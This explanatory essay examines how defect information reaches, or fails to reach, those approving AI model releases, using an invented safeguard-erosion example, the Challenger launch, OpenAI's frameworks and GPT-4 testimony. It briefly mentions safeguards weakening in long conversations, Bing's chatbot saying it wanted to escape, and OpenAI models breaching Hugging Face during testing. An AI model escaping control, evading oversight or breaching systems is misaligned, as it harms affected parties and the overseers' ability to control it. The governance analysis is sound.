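# Defect information and written records in AI model release decisions

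## How a release decision is made and where information gets lost

A release decision is the decision to make an AI model, or a changed version of one, available outside its developer, with or without limits. Large developers usually have an internal group that examines the model and then either recommends releasing it or makes the decision itself. Companies have their own names for this group, but the general term is release review body.

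The people who approve a release mostly do not test the model themselves. They depend on what testers, engineers and policy staff tell them, often in summaries that have passed through several managers. Some of the information they need concerns known defects, which are safety or readiness problems, including gaps in testing, that at least one person at the developer has identified before the release decision. Releases at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic since 2022 have raised doubts about whether the people who approved a model knew what their colleagues knew, and whether written records could settle that question afterwards. Much of the evidence in those cases consists of testimony, leaks and the companies' own accounts, so it helps to understand first how a release normally proceeds.

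### From finished training to launch

Developers outline their procedures in published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for, the safeguards these require and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded comparison of such documents, quotes one developer on the last steps before release. Research or product teams review an assessment of the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. A wider group joins the review "as needed". A leadership team then approves the model or asks for more testing or safeguards. The comparison scored this part of the framework at 75% and called for more detail on who makes the decisions and when. Those details matter most to anyone trying to work out later what the decision makers knew. The framework is also the company's own description of its procedure, which is weaker evidence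 than an account of how a particular release went.

The full sequence runs roughly as follows, with an invented defect added to show how information changes hands.

After training ends, testers question the model, try to break its safeguards and measure what it can do in fields such as biology and hacking. One tester finds that in conversations of more than forty turns, the model starts to help with requests it refused at the beginning. This happened in 12 of her 50 long conversations. She now knows more about the defect than anyone else is likely to, because she has the transcripts, the exact prompts and a fair idea of what she had no time to try.

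She enters the problem in her team's list of defects. Established risk management calls such a list a risk register. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that a register should include the risks, the assumptions behind them, the methods used to identify them, and the changes from version to version. Some entries are launch blockers, defects that the developer's own rules require someone to fix or formally accept before release. Whoever decides which entries are blockers has a large influence on who else learns about each entry.

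Her manager, who has the list but probably not the transcripts, writes a summary for the release review body that has to cover a dozen areas of testing in a few pages. The manager gives the long conversations one line, to the effect that safeguards weaken somewhat in extended use and a fix is under way, and leaves out the figure of 12 out of 50. The reviewers have information that the tester lacks, such as other teams' results, the planned launch date, and what competitors have on the market. They make a recommendation, and an executive or a committee gives the sign-off, which records approval of the release or one part of it and acceptance of the residual risk.

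The developer then releases the model, sometimes in stages. Staff may have been using it for weeks by then. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know far less about how they make those decisions than about how they decide on public releases, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. At launch or later, the developer publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card), the public report on the model's tests and safeguards.

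The person who can stop the launch has only one line in a summary, and the transcripts are with someone who lacks that authority. Any large organisation works this way, and mostly it has to, because nobody could make a decision from thousands of raw transcripts. But the quality of the decision then depends on what people leave out when they summarise.

### Why a model's defects are hard to list

An engineer can usually describe a machine's defect as a departure from its specification, such as a part that cannot bear the load it should. The specification is often based on a number for acceptable risk. In American aviation, Ziosi and colleagues note, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Developers of AI models also write detailed specifications of how a model should behave, but these do not define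 a limited set of uses. The same model may help a child with homework and run unattended inside another company's software, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse it. Whether a tester has found a defect or only an odd answer is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and an opinion is easier to leave out of a summary than a measurement is.

Small differences in prompt wording or test set-up can also shift the measurements. Testers may miss things the model can do if they give it fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than later users will have. In the invented case, a colleague who stops each conversation after ten turns finds nothing wrong, and both testers have reported correctly. A manager who has both results can honestly write "mixed". Even a sound result usually measures an ability. How much harm will follow from that ability has to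 be estimated separately, and there is little agreement so far on how to do it.

Developers also keep changing the model while they test it. A final round of training to fix problems in the long conversations produces a model that nobody has tested in full, which is why risk-management standards call for a new assessment after each safeguard is added. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to allow a safety margin for weak tests and for improvements that come after the assessment. Developers often leave this margin out, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A list of defects therefore applies to only one version of the model, and reviewers may be reading the list for an earlier version.

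### Five points of failure

Between a defect and a sound, documented decision about it, things can go wrong in five places:

1. Nobody finds the defect.
2. Someone finds it, and nobody passes it up.
3. It goes up in an altered or softened form.
4. The decision makers receive it, and other considerations outweigh it.
5. Nobody records the decision.

If nobody finds a defect, the testing is at fault and better reporting will not help. But if someone knows that an area is untested, they can tell the people making the release decision. This is often the most useful thing a tester has to report.

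People can fail to escalate a defect without acting in bad faith. Escalation means taking a problem or an objection to someone with more authority, through managers or by a separate channel. A manager might not escalate a defect because she thinks her team has solved it, or because the rules do not class it as a blocker. Softening a report is harder to detect than silence, because everyone in the chain can truthfully claim to have passed the matter on. The line about safeguards that "weaken somewhat" is technically true, but it gives a reviewer no reason to ask a question.

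When decision makers are told about a defect and release the model anyway, they have made a judgement, and no information has been lost. The judgement may be a good one, because every model has defects and a developer that waited for a model without any would release nothing. Reviewers who know about the problem with long conversations and cap their length have done their job. If they do nothing, they may have done it badly, but a fuller briefing would not have helped, though a binding rule or a different reviewer might have.

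Outsiders find release judgements hard to check. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger safeguards, rather than a stated probability of harm. Many also consider marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, which may be a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often don't specify how to combine separate risks, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should block a release. Two review bodies could reach opposite decisions on the same facts without breaking a rule.

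After a bad release, people who objected tend to feel that nobody told the decision makers, who tend to reply that they weighed everything. Both accounts can be sincere, but a decision record can show which is accurate. It consists of the documents that show what people knew, who objected, who approved and why.

A public report does not replace an internal record of the release decision. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which the Partnership on AI drew up with industry, academic and civil-society groups, treats internal documentation and public reporting as separate tasks. It says developers should document their test methods, results and limitations, along with the steps they took on the issues they found. They should also tell the public about methods, results, limitations and gaps. A system card that fully met this public reporting standard would describe the model,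 but it could leave out a tester's objection, the summary as it stood before a manager edited it, and the reason an executive gave for going ahead. The people writing the card also know how the decision came out, whereas someone writing an email the night before launch does not. The amount a company publishes therefore does not show whether it kept a usable record of its decision.

Some developers have begun to write safety cases for particular risks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to release in a given setting. It puts reasons in writing, but it is an argument for one side, and an objection appears in it only if the author chooses to answer it.

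### The Challenger launch of 1986

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented case of a launch review in which officials did not hear their engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed who had known what at each of the four levels of NASA's launch review.

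On a call the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching if the O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints were colder than 53°F. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall centre disputed the data. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour, during which one told the head of engineering to "put on his management hat". They then recommended launching, though two engineers still objected, and confirmed the recommendation in a signed fax.

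Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager, testified that he had decided not to pass Thiokol's objections up to his superiors. His subordinate Lawrence Mulloy spoke to the programme manager that night about the weather at sea but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy maintained that the matter belonged to his level and had been resolved there. He had also waived a formal launch constraint on the joint for six consecutive flights, and the top two levels of management did not know. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in a stack of readiness paperwork several inches thick, and thought it highly unlikely that fully informed decision makers would have launched that day.

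The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) agreed that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concern about the cold, but it traced the fundamental problem to several years of poor technical decisions. Information about the faulty joint had reached all levels of shuttle management, headquarters had received at least one detailed briefing, and no one had suggested grounding the fleet. On this view, managers had the facts about the joint but misjudged them, and only the objections raised the night before launch were not passed on. However, the Rogers Commission also found that NASA had minimised the joint problems in management briefings and reports as they grew. If so, headquarters had been judging a softened account. Even though the committee heard 60 witnesses and could search the Commission's entire database, it was still open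 to dispute whether headquarters had received a softened warning or had received a full one and let other concerns outweigh it.

### What silence is worth

A review body that hears of no serious defect will be somewhat reassured. How reassured it should be depends on the reporting chain, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose that a model has a 20% prior probability of having a serious defect when testing begins. Testing finds such a defect 80% of the time, and there are no false alarms. The finding must then pass through four levels of management, each of which passes it on 90% of the time. Together, the four levels pass on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of what testing finds. If a defect exists, the reviewers therefore hear of it with probability 0.8 × 0.656, or about 52.5%.

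Now suppose they hear nothing. A silent release with a defect has probability 0.20 × 0.475 = 0.095. A silent release without one has probability 0.80. The chance of a defect, given silence, is

0.095 / (0.095 + 0.80) ≈ 10.6%.

If the managers had passed on everything that testing found, the figure would be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.80), or about 4.8%. The absence of a defect report would then have cut the risk to about a quarter of its starting level, but it only cut the risk by about half because some findings were not passed on.

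In a hypothetical thousand releases, 200 have a serious defect, and the reviewers learn of the defect in 105 of these. In 55 of the remaining 95, somebody inside the company knew about the defect but the reviewers were not told. In the other 40, nobody had found it.

A second channel gives a finding another route to the review body. The tester might be able to report directly to the reviewers, or a separate team might test the model and report directly to them. The table shows how the two arrangements differ.

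| Arrangement | Reviewers hear of an existing defect | Chance of a defect if they hear nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels of management | 52.5% | 10.6% |
| Four levels, plus a direct line that the finder uses half the time | 66.2% | 7.8% |
| One level of management | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| Everything found reaches the reviewers | 80.0% | 4.8% |
| Four levels, plus a second team that also finds 80% and reports directly | 90.5% | 2.3% |

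A direct line passes on only the defects the first team has found, so it cannot bring the figure below 4.8%. A second team can lower it further because it also finds some of the defects the first team missed.

All of this optimistically assumes that the channels fail independently and that there are no false alarms. If the launch date that makes a manager drop an item also makes the tester hesitate to use the direct line, the two channels will tend to fail together and much of the gain disappears. Real reviewers also receive many warnings that come to nothing, and an extra channel brings more of them. The House Committee on Science and Technology complained that NASA's internal communications spread too much information with little regard for its importance. With more reporting, reviewers can receive word of a defect that would otherwise not have reached them and still give it too little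 weight.

The shuttle programme had other channels. During 1985 a task force of Thiokol and Marshall engineers documented its growing concern about the joints, but its line of reporting did not include the programme manager's office. NASA also kept a log of flight anomalies, which went up through that office. The programme manager told the Rogers Commission that O-ring erosion never entered the log because the booster project had not classed it as an anomaly. The Commission recommended that NASA set up a safety office independent of its other programmes, with a head who would report directly to the Administrator.

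## What developers' written procedures say about reporting, sign-off and objection

By 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, following a summit in Seoul the year before. It is often hard to tell from a framework who has to hear about a problem and who can stop a release. The Challenger inquiries had to work out the same questions about the shuttle launch afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear who had the final decision or a right of veto.

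### How twelve frameworks scored

The researchers, from SaferAI, scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria on how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores. The criteria came from a risk-management model that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had already published with others, and that drew on fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A score therefore partly reflects how closely a company's document resembles a model the scorers already favoured.

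Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. On governance alone it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap in any of the four areas. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. If that is right, most companies could have written much clearer rules about who makes decisions without waiting for new research.

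Few frameworks created a role like the independent head of safety that the Rogers Commission wanted at NASA. Anthropic scored 75% for describing an executive risk officer in detail, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. The other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, the usual way to check whether staff have followed a procedure. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, and some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

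The scores rate companies' published documents, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may differ from them. They also acknowledge that they checked only whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A careful company would therefore score badly if it hadn't published its rules, and a company could score well while ignoring its own. The scores date from 2025, and at least one of the companies has added to its rules since.

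### OpenAI's chain from test results to the board

OpenAI has published enough for an outsider to follow its written release procedure from the first test results to the board. The main source is the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025). On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit new Californian and European rules. This second framework adds some documentation duties and refers readers to an appendix of the earlier one for the details of who decides on deployment.

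The Preparedness Framework covers only some defects. In it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) that could cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the invented tester who found that safeguards weaken after forty turns saw the model then help with a pathogen, her finding would belong in this procedure. If the model gave bad advice to a lonely teenager, she would find nothing in the framework about where to report it. OpenAI handles many lesser harms through other safety measures, and in 2025 it moved persuasion from the framework to those measures. The broader governance framework of 2026 also covers manipulation and loss of control, and its examples of severe harm start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

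Before a covered release, staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores set in advance. A higher result suggests that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation". The tester's 12 failures in 50 conversations could count as one, but OpenAI does not name the people who compile the report or decide what is noteworthy.

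The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group reviews releases for the tracked risks and is a different body from the Deployment Safety Board of the GPT-4 period. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders. The two thresholds are High and Critical. A model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a model rated Critical must also have them during development.

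For a model that needs new safeguards, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to safeguards, describe how well those work, and assess the residual risk. They should also note any important limits of the information, so a gap in testing would belong here. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or tighter conditions of use. OpenAI wants the group's further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

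OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group's recommendation could differ from what most members think. The recommendation is only advice. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk. Leadership may reject the group's advice. It may also decide without the group's participation because, in OpenAI's words, the group has no ability to "filibuster". A High model still needs sufficient safeguards, but leadership makes the final decision about what is sufficient.

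After that, only the board can intervene. OpenAI created the board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. That September, the company announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it would become an independent oversight committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as members. Executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Along with the full board, it would have the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) restated this power in February 2025 and attributed it to the committee without mentioning the full board.

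Two months later, OpenAI described these powers differently in its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI does not mention the committee's power to delay a launch, so it is unclear whether the committee can still do that by itself.

A power to reverse a decision is also less useful after a launch than before it. The framework does not require leadership to show the committee a case before release, or to tell it when an executive has overruled the advisory group. Much of what the committee knows comes from the executives whose decisions it oversees, although OpenAI also promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment for its o1 model.

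The table compares the two frameworks and the 2024 announcement with what someone investigating a release would want to know.

| Question | OpenAI's written rule | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence? | Staff compile a Capabilities Report and, where needed, a Safeguards Report | Who writes them and who decides what to leave out |
| Who reviews it? | The Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if it wants them | Whether members vote |
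| Who signs? | The chief executive or a delegate | Who the delegate may be, and what form the approval takes |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board; under the 2024 announcement, the committee and the board can delay a release | Whether either must see the case before launch |
| Must anyone record dissent? | No rule | Whether a reviewer's or tester's objection stays on file |
| Can staff go around their managers? | Yes, through the Raising Concerns Policy | Whether a concern can hold up a release |
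| What must be in writing? | Both reports, the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and a justification for accepting the risk | How long OpenAI keeps them, and whether leadership must answer advice it rejects |

### Records and dissent

Under the governance framework, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. This could be very useful to a later investigator. Suppose the reviewers in the invented case accepted the risk because the product capped conversations at thirty turns. If a product team later removed the cap, anyone with the document could see that the approval no longer covered the product.

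But such a justification, like a safety case, is written to support one side. If a member of the advisory group thought the release was a mistake and lost the argument, the required documents might not record her objection. A conscientious chair would probably include it in the group's written reasoning, but no rule requires this. Nor does any rule require a record of a tester's finding that someone cut from the Capabilities Report.

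The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI employees ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. The tester could use it to check whether her long conversations were included. This is a safeguard against softened reports, because the person best able to spot the softening can see at least part of what the reviewers concluded. However, she gets a summary rather than the report, and only if she asks. OpenAI sets no deadline for providing it, so it might arrive after the launch.

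OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

### Channels around a manager

Any OpenAI employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework or a concern about how the company is applying it. OpenAI has committed to tracking and investigating possible breaches. The policy is better suited to reporting that a team skipped a required test than to the more common kind of disagreement about a release, in which an employee believes that everybody followed the procedure but got the wrong answer.

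In September 2026 OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays their story, gives the details. Any employee can flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI is to disclose a case publicly within six business days if it is ready, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger cases, particularly those involving other organisations, can take longer.

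The deadlines are the most useful part of this process, because an employee who has flagged something can tell when the answer is overdue. But the process deals with incidents, meaning things a model has already done. Employees could use it to raise some objections to a release, since a model's misconduct in training may well be a known defect by the time of the decision. The process has no obvious place for an objection that a planned test is too short.

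Written channels help only if staff are not afraid to use them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the board's committee and the advisory group in 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from safety and alignment jobs. They wrote that they had previously been free to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, but that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules now allowed. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledged that other versions were circulating. The letter is good evidence of how they saw the company, but it does not identify any concern that someone withheld. Some employees also have statutory protection, whatever the company's policies.

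Outside assessors may offer another route for reporting defects. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include protocols for settling disputes and for discussions with employees. In the earlier calculation, adding a second team of testers reduced the risk behind a silent report more than any other change. These assessors could have a similar effect if their findings reach the people who decide before the release.

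### The rewrite of 2026 and use inside the company

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explained that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds and that most of the document dated from 2023. The company promised stronger monitoring throughout development, earlier safeguards and more computing power for studying how its systems reason. It stressed that it was not taking these measures simply because its own models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

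Under the measures that Axios reported, the advisory group still advises, the chief executive still decides and the board can still reverse the decision. OpenAI also kept using the old framework while it worked on the new one. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating, and linked to the 2025 version of the framework as the standard it had applied. In that version, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It addressed the safeguards for Astra in the September post. OpenAI thus seems to have introduced the rules for the most dangerous class of model together with the first model that needed them, which made it harder for anyone to check the decision against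 a standard set beforehand.

The changes concerned earlier stages of a model's life. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, from research to internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and then to release. Decisions at each stage may go to the advisory group, and the board's committee oversees them. Under the 2025 framework, every covered deployment goes to the group, so "may" could mean a looser rule for the early stages or just be loose wording.

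Decisions on internal use need records too, but Ziosi and colleagues left recording and reporting out of their review to keep its scope manageable, so it doesn't show what those records should contain. OpenAI's rules cover some internal use. The Preparedness Framework applies to agents that only staff use, if they substantially extend what AI can do. It also requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment" if the model is rated High for cybersecurity, but OpenAI does not define "large-scale". The governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight. A team that gives forty colleagues early access to a new model could reasonably conclude that neither document requires it to ask for approval.

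### Advice or a veto

OpenAI chose to have a group advise on releases and let the chief executive decide. It could instead have given the group the power to block a release.

One argument for letting the chief executive decide is that one person then has to answer for the decision. When a committee can block a release, its members may share the responsibility so widely that none of them feels it. They also tend to suffer more for approving a bad release than for delaying a good one, even when the delay leaves people using an older model with worse defects. A reviewer with a veto can also expect the kind of pressure that Thiokol's engineers faced the night before the Challenger launch, and may be more candid if they only have to write down what they think.

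One argument for a veto is that the chief executive has to weigh safety against revenue, the launch date and the company's standing against competitors, all of which he is responsible for. An advisory group whose members he appoints for a year at a time is poorly placed to insist that he follow its advice. The SaferAI researchers point out that independent oversight in other dangerous industries helps to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. A veto is also more likely to leave a written record, because getting past it means persuading the reviewers or formally overruling them, whereas an executive can disregard advice without writing anything.

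Neither side can point to much evidence from AI companies, because outsiders rarely learn how a given release decision was made. A modest rule would provide much of a veto's benefit, at least in what decision makers know and put in writing. An executive who rejects the review body's advice would have to give written reasons and send both documents to the board before the launch. OpenAI's advisory group already puts its reasoning in writing, and the board can reverse a decision, but the company's published rules do not require anyone to send the board that reasoning in time. The rule would not help a tester whose 12 failures in 50 had been reduced to a single mild line before the advisory group met.

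## OpenAI's safety board and the GPT-4 releases, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly set up the Deployment Safety Board in 2021. It had formal power to approve releases, whereas OpenAI's present advisory group can only make recommendations. Former directors and executives have since alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, twice gave colleagues wrong information about what the safety board had approved or needed to review. They have also described a test in India that Microsoft ran without the safety board's clearance and that Altman did not mention to the directors.

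The directors sat on OpenAI's main board, which could dismiss Altman and governed the nonprofit that controlled the company. The Deployment Safety Board (the safety board) reviewed releases.

Most of what the public knows about these events came out years later. In 2024, Helen Toner, a former director, spoke about her distrust of Altman. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal published a detailed account in 2025, and Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published another in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. That spring, several witnesses testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now has a competing company.

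Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a remark to a reporter, because witnesses can be prosecuted for lying and the other side's lawyers can question them. But witnesses may still be repeating what someone else told them.

### A review body with two owners

Microsoft (2023) described the safety board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and the board reviewed any model that reached one before it was first released or used in another product. Staff prepared "detailed artefacts" for the review, recording how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. These covered attempts to break the model's safeguards and, where appropriate, tests by outsiders. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately and could add further safeguards and measure their effect. It wrote that the board had reviewed several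 advanced models, including GPT-4.

OpenAI told the same summit, in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, that the safety board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models" above a certain threshold. By that description, Microsoft needed approval too. But both companies wrote their papers about a year after the India test, to persuade a government that they were careful. The papers are good evidence of how the companies wanted the process to look by late 2023, but weaker evidence of the rules in force in 2022. Microsoft did not explain who sat on the board, how members reached a decision, or what would happen if one company went ahead without the other.

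The safety board's approval also did not rule out serious defects in a feature reviewed in 2022. In her deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. But a director could tell from an approval that people other than those building the feature had examined it.

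OpenAI soon changed this arrangement and announced its advisory group in December 2023 (Reuters, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, 2023).

### Features that Altman said had approval

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The New Yorker* reports that Toner asked for the documents and found that the most contested features had not been approved.

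The two versions are compatible, but they may not be independent. Only people at the meeting could say what Altman had told the directors, and Toner was the one who checked it. If both sets of reporters relied on her or on the same few colleagues, the second article adds little to the first. Both are also press accounts, not sworn testimony.

Even if Toner's finding was correct, it does not show why Altman's statement was wrong. He may have known that two of the features had no approval. Or he may have relied on a hurried summary from his staff, or mistaken an encouraging discussion at the safety board for a decision. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need to see what Altman had received before the meeting. The records Toner obtained could show what the safety board had decided, but not necessarily what Altman believed about it.

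The error would have mattered whatever its cause. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a review that received no report of a defect roughly halved the risk, so a director who wrongly believed that a feature had passed review would think the risk was about half its actual size. She would also have no reason to ask further questions, such as when the review would end.

Toner asked for the documents behind a spoken assurance. Because written records existed, she could use them to correct what she had heard, apparently without help from anyone who had been involved. This is the only one of the three episodes in which a director could do that. The published accounts do not establish that OpenAI went on to release the other features without approval, so her request may have had an effect, or the safety board may have reviewed them anyway.

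The directors were also uneasy because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling them beforehand. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of any communication, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. Zilis now works for a Musk company and is the mother of four of his children, which is a reason for caution about her evidence. But Tasha McCauley, also a director then, testified that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch ChatGPT.

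### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft supplied the computers OpenAI used to develop its models, and could put the models into its own products. In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had completed its review. According to Madhyamam's summary of *The New Yorker*'s account, OpenAI had advised against the test. Altman did not mention the test during a meeting of the directors, and an OpenAI employee told McCauley about it informally afterwards.

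Whether Altman concealed the test depends on what he knew by then. Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time, which is hard to square with its report that OpenAI had advised against it. Staff below the leadership may have given the advice, or the leaders may have known of the proposal but not that Microsoft had gone ahead. At least one employee knew of the test by the end of the directors' meeting, but that does not prove Altman did. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI during this period, told *The New Yorker* that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". If he is right, the problem extended well beyond one person's silence at the meeting.

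Microsoft's public statements about whether it had tested GPT-4 in India were inconsistent. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This could be true even if Microsoft later switched the tests to GPT-4. Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, then told the New York Times that GPT-4 had not been involved. Microsoft eventually confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, as Madhyamam reported. That confirmation is the strongest evidence that the tests used GPT-4, because Microsoft had earlier denied it and had nothing to gain from admitting it.

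The tests in India may also have exposed a defect. Fortune (2023) found that a user there had reported disturbing replies from Bing on 23 November 2022. The following February, the New York Times put on its front page a conversation in which Bing's chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine and declared its love for the columnist Kevin Roose. The user in India may have been talking to a different model, because Microsoft had tested several there. Even if it was the same model, the complaint would have made the defect known to Microsoft only if somebody at the company read it and recognised the problem.

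Microsoft wrote in its 2023 summit paper that specialists had tested Bing's chat feature many times before the limited preview. It listed a cap on the number of exchanges in a session among its safeguards, to limit "conversational drift". A completed review might have led to such a cap sooner, but there is no way to tell.

Rosie Campbell testified about the missing review in May 2026. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its artificial general intelligence (AGI) readiness team until the company disbanded it in 2024. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported her testimony that Microsoft had deployed the model before the safety board had evaluated it. Campbell said that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, with safety procedures that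 people could rely on others to follow.

Campbell's testimony was measured and did not entirely favor Musk. Under cross-examination she agreed that OpenAI probably needed a great deal of money to pursue its goals, and gave her "speculative opinion" that its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. Her concession about the risk also matters for judging the episode, because it means that a review probably would not have prevented serious harm.

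A threshold can exempt small tests of fairly safe models from a review meant for dangerous ones, which leaves reviewers more time for hard cases. But someone has to decide which tests are exempt, and if the company that wants to run a test decides alone, the review applies only when that company thinks it should. In this case, a written waiver from the safety board would have let the test proceed and recorded who had judged the risk to be small.

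David Schizer, an expert witness and former dean of Columbia Law School, took much the same view. He said that if a company's rules require a safety review, the review needs to happen. Musk's side was paying him, but his argument does not depend on any disputed fact.

The India test also exposed a weakness in having two owners. OpenAI could refuse its approval, but Microsoft was apparently able to start the test anyway. The requirement to get the safety board's approval was therefore an agreement between business partners that protected users only as far as both kept to it.

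### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when the company prepared GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that it announced in November 2023. In a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that, according to the legal department, the model did not have to go through the safety board.

When a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which cites The Verge's coverage. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive and the company's former general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She testified that she then made sure the model went through the safety board.

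This is the best-supported of the three accounts. Altman spoke to Murati herself, she checked with the person whose opinion he had apparently relied on, and she testified under oath. She knows firsthand what each man told her, but her "no" concerns what Altman believed when he spoke, which she could only infer from the mismatch between their statements.

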